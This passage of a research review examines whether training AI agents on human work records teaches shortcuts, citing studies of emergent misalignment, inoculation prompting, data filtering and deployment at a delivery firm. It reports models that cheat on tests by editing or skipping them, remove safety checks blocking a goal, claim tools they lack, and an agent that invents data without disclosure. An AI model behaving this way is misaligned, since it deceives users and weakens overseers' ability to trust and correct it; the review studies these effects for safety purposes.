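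Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects led to broad misalignment, unlike training on correct answers. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. This may be partly because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the researchers did not count as misaligned.

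To find out why fine-tuning on bad advice made models misaligned in other ways, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they called the toxic persona, was most active on text quoting morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice and also do other bad things.

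On this account, the effect of training on a skipped receipt check depends on what sort of person the model associates with skipping it. A tired clerk and an embezzler may leave the same record, but they would behave very differently in other tasks.

### Models trained to cheat on tests

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring method. It is closer to a workplace shortcut than bad advice is. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that changed or skipped the code's tests, or hardcoded the expected results. They also studied a version of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, that had learned to cheat on about 80 percent of programming tasks because its grader didn't detect the cheating.

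Neither model gave any misaligned answers on the main evaluation. But both more often claimed to have answers that required tools they did not have, and removed safety checks that blocked a goal. GPT-4o also invented more facts about events after its training data ended. Training on this cheating had a narrower effect than training on bad advice, but a firm would worry about dishonesty about work and weaker oversight in an agent that approves invoices.

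In *School of Reward Hacks*, Mia Taylor and colleagues tested whether training on even minor cheating has wider effects. They fine-tuned models on examples of gaming the scoring of low-stakes tasks, and the models became broadly misaligned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in *Inoculation Prompting*, using the same data and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A control dataset of similar examples without the cheating did not have this effect.

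A model can become misaligned even when its training data contains no bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. It is therefore hard to predict from a shortcut's harmfulness alone whether learning it will affect a model's behaviour elsewhere.

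### How much bad data it takes

Real records mix good work with bad, so Wang and colleagues varied the proportions while keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Broad misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice was subtly wrong. With code, it appeared when 75 percent of the examples were insecure, and it was mild. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 percent, where the evaluation showed no change in behaviour.

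Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, found a higher threshold. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code, finance, health and law data in which between 10 and 90 percent of the examples were wrong. According to their graph of moral alignment, noticeable effects appeared only when more than 75 percent were wrong, and incorrect code had no effect at any proportion.

The paper's account of smaller proportions of wrong data is inconsistent. For data that is 10 to 25 percent wrong, the abstract describes a dramatic loss of skill in the subject but no loss of moral alignment. The results section describes both effects as insignificant, and the discussion describes a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers. The graph is probably the safest guide, but the paper is weak evidence for any precise threshold.

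Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models at temperature 0, which may explain part of their disagreement with Wang and colleagues. If a model would give a malicious answer to a question one time in five, repeated sampling at a higher temperature would probably reveal this, but sampling at temperature 0 would not, because it returns only the most likely answer. The two studies also used different training data.

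Differences in grading make such comparisons harder still. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that measured rates of misalignment depend heavily on the choice of questions, the model that grades the answers and the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned. The researchers tested eight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways.

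Thresholds also depend on whether the test questions resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on varying mixes of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as Python code, a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22 percent of the time.

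| Study | Training data | Bad share at which broad misalignment appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong and correct health advice | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure and secure code | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong and correct advice on health, finance or law | Above 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong and correct code | Not at any share up to 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, ordinary questions | Insecure code and conversations | Almost none up to 90% |
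| Dubiński and colleagues, questions formatted like code | Insecure code and conversations | 5% |

There is no single safe proportion of bad data. The last two rows come from the same experiment, with differently worded test questions. The wording matters for an agent trained on workplace traces because its ordinary work looks just like its training data. A developer who tests it with general questions may miss a problem that appears only when the agent opens the invoicing software.

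### Repairing a model with good examples

Emergent misalignment can be easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. It then gave misaligned answers only 0.1 percent of the time. The same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5 percent.

But the original habit was more persistent. With further training, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the model repaired with secure code. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) reports a similar pattern from experiments that blended weights fine-tuned on bad advice with weights fine-tuned on unrelated, harmless data. As the share of harmless weights grew, broad misalignment faded before the narrow habit of giving bad advice did. A firm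 could therefore train its agent on general good conduct, see it pass a safety test, and still have an agent that doesn't open receipts.

Dubiński and colleagues found that repair could also leave some broad misalignment. They trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41 percent, when the instructions resembled its coding data. That is still very low, so repair after training worked much better in this test than mixing good and bad data from the start.

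Mixing in good data doesn't always reduce misalignment much, even on ordinary questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated conversations to training sets of bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly. The subject of the advice affected misalignment far more than the mixing did.

### Labelling the behaviour during training

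Inoculation prompting changes the instructions in the training data but not the recorded behaviour. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains the model, and removes the instruction before people use it. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers to maths problems, with the answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When the training data included an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals.

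The method also worked when only some of the examples contained the unwanted behaviour. In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After the researchers added the instruction to only the Spanish half, the model answered reliably in French.

They suggest that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising, so that training changes the model less. The behavioural cloning formula gives a rough idea of why. If people skip a check with frequency *p* and the model currently skips it with probability *q*, training pushes the model's log-odds of skipping upwards in proportion to

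*p* − *q*

Suppose the clerk skips 80 percent of checks and an untrained model skips 5 percent. The push is the difference, 0.75. If an instruction to approve invoices without opening receipts raises the model's skip rate to 75 percent, the push falls to 0.05. The model then has little left to learn about skipping, and what it does learn may depend on the instruction being present.

A firm could add this instruction to the 800 records where the clerk skipped the check and leave the other 200 unchanged. When run without the instruction, the agent might then do the check, as the clerk did in the 200 careful records. The firm would first have to identify the 800 records and decide that the skipped step was worth doing. It could then delete those records instead, but labelling them would keep whatever else they teach about using the software.

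The same idea reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to datasets of insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, and broad misalignment fell sharply in all three. The models still wrote insecure code or showed the other narrow habits, probably because the instruction described malice in general. An instruction about coding errors also reduced misalignment, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors did not.

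An inoculation prompt works best if it produces the unwanted behaviour before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to bring out bad advice often failed to do so, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests. This should be less of a problem with shortcuts, because most models would presumably skip a receipt if told to.

Dubiński and colleagues found that models inoculated against insecure code behaved well without any instruction but often gave misaligned answers when given harmless instructions, such as a request to be truthful. In another experiment, they inoculated a model with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Telling the model never to adopt one then brought back the behaviour they had tried to prevent. The model had apparently linked the behaviour to the general form or wording of the instruction rather than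 its meaning.

Anthropic has had more success with inoculation during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent and began using the method to train its Claude models. Dubiński's team tested two possible reasons for the difference.

One possible reason is that, in reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers. After GPT-4.1 learned from examples it had written itself to answer trivia questions wrongly, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 12 percent of the time when the inoculation prompt was repeated. With examples from another model, the figure was 22 percent. The other possible reason is that Anthropic's models wrote out their reasoning during training. In a test with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind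 each wrong answer reduced misalignment from 18 to 3 percent, although part of this improvement occurred when the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only its empty markers.

Workplace traces lack both advantages, because a person rather than the model produced the behaviour and the record seldom contains that person's reasons. Inoculation might therefore work less well on a clerk's log than it did for Anthropic, unless the developer adds plausible reasons, such as a note that the clerk was behind on a quota.

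### Deleting harmful actions

A developer might prefer to remove bad actions before training. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested this on artificial records of agents using software tools. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records in which an agent completed its task but also caused some harm. In one, an agent analysing student quizzes slowed down an unrelated program that monitored the campus printers. Gemini then removed the harmful actions to make a second dataset, and wrote a third that was harmless from the start.

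Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on each dataset and placed it in a scenario where it could leak confidential information. The table shows how often the model leaked it in 1,000 trials. The table also includes results for harmless records written by Claude and for a public dataset of tool use.

| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
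| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude | 11.0% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful records with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful records | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that asking Gemini for harmful behaviour affected the whole record, perhaps through the choice or order of tools. The experiment doesn't show which features of the record were responsible. The effect may be narrow, because the experiment used one model and one version of the scenario, and the trained models showed no scheming in a separate set of tests.

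Human records might have a similar influence if a clerk's carelessness affects more than the receipt check they skip. The same clerk may also accept default categories and click through warnings. Deleting the approvals made without receipts would leave these other habits in the rest of the log.

Developers sometimes delete actions from screen recordings, but this also works poorly for shortcuts, because a skipped check leaves no action to delete. The developer would have to remove the whole case or insert the missing step. Inserting it would require knowing what was on the receipt and what a careful clerk would have done about it.

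Fine-tuning on harmless records can make a model more likely to carry out harmful requests. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on ordinary demonstrations of web browsing and programming. A small Llama model then completed 62 percent of harmful web tasks, up from 24 percent, and refused 8 percent, down from 32 percent. Part of the rise in completed tasks probably reflects skill, because the model also became much better at harmless web tasks, but skill doesn't explain why it refused less often. The training examples contained no harmful requests, so the model got no practice refusing them.

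Refusals fell in most of the tests, though they rose slightly for two models on web tasks. If a firm's agent becomes more willing to do harmful things after training on clerks' logs, the shortcuts in those logs may not be responsible. To find out, the firm would need to compare the agent with one trained on the same number of records of careful work.

### Mistakes that people really made

Researchers produced nearly all the bad data in the experiments on broad misconduct by asking models for wrong or harmful output. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, say that language models generated every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment. Clerks who skip receipts aren't trying to write bad examples, so these experiments may overstate the effect of training a model on their logs.

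Wang and colleagues tested the effect of training on genuine human errors. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 functions with security flaws from real software projects, on about 5,000 poor answers to maths questions, and on flawed general questions and answers. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but also confused ones. Among models that remained coherent, misalignment was below 1 percent for every dataset.

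Good human data had much the same effect as flawed human data, and neither activated the toxic persona feature much. When GPT-4o lightly reworded some of the human answers, the models trained on them were less confused and less misaligned. So the problem seems to come mostly from training on text unlike the model's own rather than from the human errors. The researchers do not rule out emergent misalignment from human data that is more clearly malicious.

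Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for such data and selected those that most strongly activated features linked to misalignment. Many were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but when a model turned the same content into pairs of instructions and responses, training on the pairs did change behaviour. The conversion altered both the format and the wording, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

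Together, the two studies suggest that neither human error nor a model's wording is enough to cause broad misconduct. The pairs that did cause it presented villainous material as an assistant's replies. A workplace trace also shows an agent what to do when given a task, so its format offers less protection against this than a web page's. However, most of its content is far less sinister than the material in those pairs.

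The idea that training strengthens certain characters suggests why ordinary shortcuts might do less damage than harmful advice. Suppose an honest adviser gives harmful advice 2 percent of the time and a malicious one gives it 90 percent of the time. Each piece of harmful advice multiplies the odds that the adviser is malicious by 45. Suppose also that honest clerks skip 80 percent of checks and dishonest ones skip 95 percent. A skipped check multiplies the odds that the clerk is dishonest by only 1.19, while a completed check divides them by 4. Four skipped checks and one completed check therefore roughly halve those odds.

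The comparison with Bayes' theorem shows why a common shortcut need not imply bad character, although training a neural network is not the same as applying the theorem. But a model could correctly treat the clerk as honest and still copy the 80 percent skip rate.

Shortcuts that involve a false statement may be riskier. Suppose the software makes the clerk tick a box confirming that the receipt matches, and the clerk ticks it without looking. The record then contains a false report as well as a missing step, which is closer to the cheating that made OpenAI's models more deceptive. None of these experiments trained a model on human records of that kind. A firm that did so would need to test separately whether its agent opens the receipts and whether it is truthful about having done so.

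## Agents trained on recorded computer use

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Developers already train them on recordings of people, mostly paid demonstrators, and usually test whether an agent finishes a task, so the results provide little direct evidence about workplace shortcuts. But this research does show how developers clean recordings, and cleaning can make a shortcut more or less common in the data before training starts.

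### Recordings with the mistakes left in

OpenCUA is an open project led from the University of Hong Kong. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 22,625 recorded tasks, which average 18.6 steps each. About 600 students, contractors and crowdworkers recorded the tasks on their own computers. A background program saved screen video, mouse and keyboard activity, and a text description of the buttons and fields on display. People were given a list of popular applications and websites, mostly chose their own tasks, and could review and edit a recording before submitting it, so they were demonstrating tasks rather than working through a queue with a quota.

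Earlier projects had asked for recordings without mistakes. Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement because an agent that sees only flawless work doesn't learn to notice errors and recover from them.

A raw recording can contain thousands of tiny events, so the researchers' software compresses it, merging a run of scrolling into one scroll and a run of keypresses into one piece of text. It then pairs each click with a screenshot from before the mouse started moving, because a cursor resting on the right button would reveal where to click. This compression can erase evidence of care. If a clerk opens a receipt, reads it without touching the mouse and closes it, the compressed actions may be the same whether the clerk read for half a second or thirty seconds.

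An agent trained directly on the pairs of screenshots and actions completed only 4.4 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks. The full OpenCUA method, which adds written reasoning to each step and mixes in other kinds of training data, reached 18.5 percent with about the same number of recordings.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, wrote the reasoning. It first compared the screenshots before and after each action to judge whether the action was correct and necessary. If it wasn't, the model noted why, and the researchers left that step out of the training targets. The model then wrote reasoning that could have led to each remaining action, using the goal, the earlier actions and its notes on them.

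A bad step stays in the history that the agent sees, but the agent doesn't learn to repeat it. If someone opens the wrong menu and then goes back, the agent learns to go back but not to open that menu.

In a test with 17,000 recordings, replacing the shorter reasoning from an earlier project with the new reasoning raised the success rate from 11.5 to 15.3 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent had become better at correcting itself. The test changed the reasoning as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the treatment of bad steps contributed.

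### What the scores measure

In 2025, the largest OpenCUA model completed 45.0 percent of tasks on a corrected version of OSWorld, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 61.4 percent. Agents have improved a lot since then. In June 2026, the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (SeerRay Team, 2026) compared agents on RealMobile, a set of 100 tasks on real phones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 85 percent, Seed 2.0 Pro 80 percent, Xiaomi's much smaller agent 72 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 60 percent. Xiaomi's agent also completed 78.9 percent of AndroidWorld, an older benchmark that runs on simulated phones. Phone and desktop scores aren't directly comparable, and today's best agents probably do better than these.

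An agent can score well on a benchmark like OSWorld while skipping checks, because a script grades whether the agent completed each task. A similar script for invoices would probably give full marks to an agent that approved the right invoice without opening the receipt.

RealMobile comes closer to what a firm would need. It gives credit for intermediate goals and a score of zero for certain actions, such as spending money without permission. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst in the category that tests whether an agent refuses costly or irreversible actions and recognises impossible requests, completing 62.5 percent of its 16 tasks. A firm could use the same design and make opening the receipt an intermediate goal.

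### Steps that look redundant

OpenCUA's rule for bad steps could make a shortcut more common. A useful check often leaves the screen as it was, as when a clerk opens a receipt, sees that it matches the invoice and closes it. A model that judges these steps from screenshots might well label them redundant. It is less likely to flag an approval made without the check, because the click does what the task requires and the skipped check isn't in the recording.

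Suppose the reviewing model marks half of the clerk's 200 receipt checks as redundant. The training targets for an invoice with an unread receipt would then be 800 approvals and 100 receipt openings, so the share that skip the receipt would rise from 80 to 89 percent. This is an inference that the OpenCUA ablation doesn't test. A developer could reduce the risk by giving the reviewing model the firm's written procedure, but the model might then mark clerks as wrong for leaving out the obsolete address form.

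Xiaomi's developers use a narrower rule. Their software looks for an action, or a short group of actions, repeated several times in a row. Such repetition usually means the agent was stuck or a page was slow to load. As in OpenCUA, the repeated steps stay in the history, but the agent doesn't learn to produce them. It does learn the step that ends the repetition, such as going back and trying another menu.

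The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* describes this rule for recordings of another AI agent, and its effect on human logs is uncertain. The rule could remove a clerk's second look at a receipt. It could also remove most of a run of forty unchecked approvals, because they repeat the same few clicks. This would filter out the shortcut by accident, much as merging near-identical examples would.

Xiaomi also has people repair failed runs. An annotator replays the run, finds the first important mistake and supplies the correct action, which becomes the training target for that step. This method could put a missing check back into the data. But the annotators start from failed runs, and most runs with a skipped check look successful, so an annotator would seldom see the shortcut.

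### Steps that a model cannot predict

In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with about 170,000 steps from public datasets of phone and web use and removed those that looked like noise. A model with 8 billion parameters predicted each step ten times, and the researchers dropped the step if fewer than three predictions matched the recorded action. A larger model then checked whether each recorded click had landed on the intended button. About 81,000 steps remained.

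Roughly a fifth of the examples in AndroidControl, one of the public benchmarks, had wrong action types or positions. On a corrected version of its harder tasks, an agent trained on data cleaned with all the filters chose the right next action 4.5 percentage points more often than one trained on the unfiltered data.

But a rare, careful action can also be hard to predict. On the invoices, the filter's effect depends on how often the predicting model would open the receipt. The table applies the rule of three matches in ten to the clerk's 800 skipped checks and 200 completed ones, assuming that all the invoices look alike and that the ten predictions are independent.

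| How often the predicting model opens the receipt | Completed checks kept | Skipped checks kept | Skip rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 800 | 93% |
| 50% | 189 | 756 | 80% |
| 80% | 200 | 258 | 56% |
| 95% | 200 | 9 | 4% |

The filter amplifies the shortcut if the predicting model skips receipts about as often as the clerk does, and almost eliminates it if the model nearly always opens them, perhaps because it has learned some bookkeeping. The clerk's log is the same in each case, so the cleaned data partly reflects how the predicting model would do the job.

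Unusual cases are probably at the greatest risk. When a receipt doesn't match, a clerk might search for an old contract or write to the supplier, and a small model is unlikely to predict this three times in ten. The log already contains very few such cases, and the filter could remove the steps that show how to handle them. Yang and colleagues did not test the filter on workplace checks, so the table and these examples are also inference.

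### Rewarding the recorded action

Yang and colleagues follow cloning with reinforcement learning, in which the agent proposes an action and earns a reward if it matches the recorded one. They point out that several actions may be right in a given situation but the recording contains only one, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake. They therefore weaken the penalty for some mismatches and discourage the agent from moving too far from the cloned model.

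Their analysis assumes that the recorded action is always a valid one. Harmful shortcuts violate that assumption. Suppose the agent checks a share *c* of invoices and the clerk checks 20 percent. The probability that the agent's action matches the clerk's is

0.2*c* + 0.8(1 − *c*) = 0.8 − 0.6*c*

This is highest when *c* is zero, so an agent that maximises the reward never checks. The reward amplifies the shortcut, just as always taking the most likely action does. Keeping the agent close to the cloned model would limit the change, but the reward would still make it check less often.

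### How people and agents do the same work

An agent may also use different tools from the person it copies. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 people and four AI agents on 16 tasks, such as analysing data and designing a web page. A language model helped group the clicks and commands into larger steps. The people and the agents shared 83 percent of these steps and nearly always took them in the same order. But the agents wrote programs for almost everything, while the people used a wide range of ordinary applications. About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools, so logs of human work may contain a fair amount of AI work.

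The difference in tools affects how work is checked. Skilled workers often checked intermediate results, for instance by opening a file to see whether an image had come out properly. They did this more often when they had made the result with a program. When they worked directly on the screen, they could see each change as they made it and had less need for a separate check. An agent that learns the steps of a spreadsheet user but does the work in code may therefore omit a check that the user made just by looking, because the recording contains no action for it.

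In one task, the agents had to copy data from images of bills into a spreadsheet. One agent couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible figures without disclosing that it had invented them. When the researchers added the human workflow to its instructions, the agent looked at the bills one by one, extracted the data and solved the task. On another task, where an agent had got stuck looking for files, the human workflow didn't help. Wang, Shao and colleagues think the agent already knew the procedure but couldn't carry it out.

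These are only two cases, and the agent read the human procedure rather than training on it. Still, they suggest that recordings are most useful when an agent lacks a method. An agent that copies the clerks' habit of skipping receipts can usually open them, so it doesn't lack a method.

In the same study, when an agent invented data, the language model's descriptions of the agent's steps often just repeated the original instruction, such as extracting data from the receipts. A summary of the clerk's log could likewise describe forty unchecked invoices as "checked and approved".

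### Skills and the value of outcome labels

Traces can also be turned into skills, which are written instructions that an agent consults. Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, measured how much outcome labels improve skills. The researchers, from MIT and Microsoft, used two benchmarks. ThinkingBox-Bench has 516 business support tasks, such as handling returns and hotel bookings, and an agent passes a task only if the company's records end up exactly right. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, law and management consulting.

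The traces came from an AI agent running GPT-5.4, which had attempted each task ten times without a skill. The main comparison used tasks that the agent had passed between three and seven times. The same model then wrote a skill from up to 50 of these runs at a time, with three successful runs and two failed ones from each task. In one condition the runs were labeled as successes or failures, and in the other the model saw the same runs in the same order without labels. Another set of skills came only from successful runs on easier tasks.

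The model wrote each skill either as a workflow plan, which lists steps in order, or as an "ontology", which describes the relevant records, states and rules without prescribing an order. The researchers then tested the skills on tasks that hadn't been used to create them. Without a skill, the agent passed 48.9 percent of attempts on ThinkingBox-Bench and 26.6 percent on APEX-Agents. The table shows how many percentage points the pass rate changed from these baselines when the agent had a skill.

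| Evidence for the skill | ThinkingBox, workflow plan | ThinkingBox, ontology | APEX, workflow plan | APEX, ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | +2.4 | −0.5 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Mixed runs, with labels | +3.8 | +2.9 | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| The same mixed runs, without labels | +1.0 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Averaged over both kinds of skill, withholding the labels lowered scores by 3.1 points on ThinkingBox-Bench (95 percent interval, 1.4 to 4.7) and by 0.3 points on APEX-Agents (−0.8 to 1.4, which includes no effect). The 3.1-point loss is large compared with the gains from skills. Without labels, skills brought no clear overall improvement on either benchmark.

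Labels didn't always help. They show whether a run succeeded, but not which of its steps made it succeed. For car insurance tasks, the workflow plan written without labels raised the pass rate by 7.0 points, and the one written with labels raised it by 3.7. In the runs the researchers inspected, the plan written with labels had turned one US state's requirement into a general rule.

The comparison may also misstate the value of the labels. Kang and colleagues changed both the labels and the instructions for writing the skill, so the difference reflects both changes. They also used the outcomes to choose the runs for the unlabelled condition, which a firm without outcome labels couldn't do.

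Labels might help less with human shortcuts than with these agents' failures. Every task in the main comparison had both successful and failed runs, so the model could look for differences between them. But skipping a receipt check usually leads to the same result as completing it. Suppose one invoice in a hundred overcharges, and a firm gives the model 50 invoice traces, in 40 of which the clerk skipped the check. There is a 67 percent chance (0.99⁴⁰) that none of those 40 invoices overcharged. In that case every trace would be labeled a success, and the labels would give the model no reason to recommend the check. A firm could make the labels more useful by deliberately including invoices on which an audit had found an overpayment.

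### Skills from human recordings

*Work2Skill* (2026) writes skills from recordings of people. It cites two commercial products built on the same idea, OpenAI's Record & Replay and Claude's Record a skill. In one example, the request "submit my reimbursement" doesn't specify which website to use, which receipts to attach or what to check before submitting. A recording of someone who knows the procedure can supply these details.

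The researchers collected 350 demonstrations, about eight and a half hours of recordings, on tasks from two computer-use benchmarks. An AI agent reads the list of actions and looks at screenshots or parts of the video when something is unclear. It then writes a skill containing the rules, the order of dependent steps and the checks that show when the task is complete. If the recording doesn't settle a question, the skill must include a check for it or state the limitation. The agent doesn't test the skill before finishing it, and the final automatic review checks the format, not whether the instructions are right.

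With these skills, four models scored 4.67 to 10.54 points higher on one benchmark and 3.11 to 7.50 points higher on the other than they did without them. These gains are on the same tasks people had demonstrated, so they don't show how well the skills carry over to new work.

The demonstrators also had to verify their final result, and the researchers discarded any recording that left out a key operation or ended in the wrong state. The skills therefore came from people who were deliberately doing the job properly. The rule about key operations would remove all 800 invoices with skipped checks from the clerk's log, but only if someone had first decided that opening the receipt is a key operation. A skill written from the remaining 200 would probably include the check. If the firm removed only the invoices that ended in an overpayment, it would remove about 8 of the 800, and the skip rate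 in the remaining log would still be 79.8 percent.

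## Systems deployed on records of real decisions

Some firms already use systems built from records of their employees' real decisions. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one at SF Express, the Chinese delivery company where they work. The company's auditors handle appeals about liability for damaged parcels. For each appeal, they consult several internal programs, approve or reject it, and assign it a category.

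Recording software captured two expert auditors' clicks, keystrokes and browser activity, and used parcel numbers to divide the recordings into 555 cases. An AI model turned 476 of these cases into structured records of what the auditor looked at, what they decided and their apparent reasoning. A language model then wrote rules from the records. The auditors had agreed to be recorded, but they were doing their normal jobs, so the recordings are traces of real work.

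### Refining the rules

The first set of rules didn't help. On 111 cases, five language models matched the auditors' decisions 69.2 percent of the time on average with the rules and 70.3 percent without them. On another 139 cases, the rules lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 82.7 to 74.1 percent but raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.5, a weaker model, from 50.4 to 73.2 percent. Zha and colleagues think that strong models follow written rules even when they would decide better without them. If so, a shortcut written into the rules could lead a model to skip a check even when it has already learned why the check matters.

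The researchers then refined the rules in eight rounds. In each round, a model applied the current rules to 10 to 20 new cases, and the researchers compared its decisions with the auditors'. They sorted the errors by cause: a missing rule, a wrong rule, or two conflicting rules. They fixed each cause once instead of patching every case, and checked that the fixes didn't change decisions that had been right. This took about 70 hours of expert time. An automated version, in which language models diagnosed the errors and rewrote the rules, cost $5 to $10 and was about as accurate on approvals and rejections.

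In the fifth round, accuracy fell from 90 to 70 percent, and the errors revealed two undocumented conventions. One program displayed the current liability code instead of the original, so a code that looked like grounds for rejection might be one a reviewer had just assigned. A "C:" at the start of a reviewer's comment meant the reviewer was reassigning liability and had therefore approved the appeal. A later round revealed a third convention, that headquarters might take some action on a case without granting the appellant's request.

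The recordings preserved these conventions, which the company had never written down in a manual. But the conventions are about how to read a reviewer's decision, not how to make one. The case files apparently included codes and comments from the review itself, so some of the measured accuracy may come from recognising a decision already recorded there.

### Approving by default

For live use, a member of the team turned the rules into about 1,200 lines of ordinary program code and kept adjusting it for 22 days. Auditors still decided every case, with the system's answer as advice. Zha and colleagues say the deployment covered 3,349 cases, but that is the total of their three test sets, and the largest dates from just before the 22 days. The table compares the system with a rule that approves every appeal.

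| Test cases | Number | Accuracy of approving everything | Accuracy of the system | Share of the auditors' rejections that the system also rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the rules | 993 | 74.6% | 79.6% | 39% |
| Held out | 1,462 | 76.6% | 77.3% | 29% |
| From a recent week | 894 | 74.6% | 76.8% | 34% |

The held-out cases are the best test, because the team wrote some rules in response to the recent week. On the held-out cases, the system agreed with the auditors on only about ten more appeals than it would have by approving everything. The published rates imply that it rejected about 187 of these appeals, of which the auditors had rejected 99 and approved 88. The 95 percent interval for its accuracy, 75.3 to 79.3 percent, includes the accuracy of approving everything.

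The new system still improved on the company's previous one, in which a language model made every decision. The previous system scored 72.7 percent on the development cases, worse than approving everything. But on the 139 cases used to test the written rules, the new system scored 74.1 percent, while approving everything would have scored 77.0 percent.

The auditors rejected 23 percent of the held-out appeals and the system rejected about 13 percent, so it amplified their tendency to approve. One reason is a rule that approves any case the earlier rules leave unresolved if the audit record lists the packaging as intact and nothing strongly suggests that the appeal should fail. If the auditors sometimes approved appeals without investigating them, the system would do so even more often.

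The program also omits a useful written rule, which is to reject an appeal if an earlier audit has settled the point and the appellant offers no new evidence. This rule would have improved accuracy by less than the team's two-point threshold on the development cases, but by about 6 points on the 139 other cases. A threshold like this can exclude a check that matters in only a small share of cases.

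Zha and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 decide the unresolved cases, which were otherwise approved by default. The model received 13 to 20 percent of the cases in each test set. Accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.6 percent on the development cases, from 77.3 to 74.4 percent on the held-out cases, and from 76.8 to 72.5 percent on the recent ones.

The language model rejected more appeals, and each rejection counted as an error if the auditors had approved the appeal. On the held-out cases, these supposed errors probably rose from 86 to 140. The paper gives the starting figure as 59, but its other results fit much better if it mistakenly swapped the starting figures for two test sets.

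These results can't show whether the model or the auditors were right. If the auditors had investigated each appeal, the model was refusing valid ones, but if they had been approving appeals without checking them, some of its rejections may have been correct. One result counts against the idea that the model was simply more careful. When Claude decided all the development cases with a minimal prompt, the auditors had rejected only 23 percent of the appeals that it rejected, slightly less than their rejection rate for all appeals. A careful judge should have been better than chance at finding the appeals that even hurried auditors rejected. The model's poor performance still doesn't show that the auditors were right to approve the appeals they did.

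Accuracy also gives wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections equal weight, but in a code comment, the company's programmers recommended rejecting too much rather than too little, because staff can review a rejection but cannot reverse an approval. On the held-out cases, letting the language model decide added about 54 rejections that the auditors disagreed with and 12 that they agreed with. If a wrongful approval does the company more than four or five times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, the version with the language model would have been better for the company, even if the auditors were right every time.

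### Scoring by agreement

The auditors' decisions were both the example for the agent to copy and the standard for scoring it, so the scoring rewards copying their mistakes. Suppose the auditors wrongly approve 20 percent of all appeals and decide the rest correctly. An agent that decides every appeal correctly will score 80 percent, lower than the 100 percent an exact copy of the auditors would score.

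This kind of scoring can also rank imperfect agents in the wrong order. Take one agent that is right 90 percent of the time and whose errors are unrelated to the auditors'. It agrees with them when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

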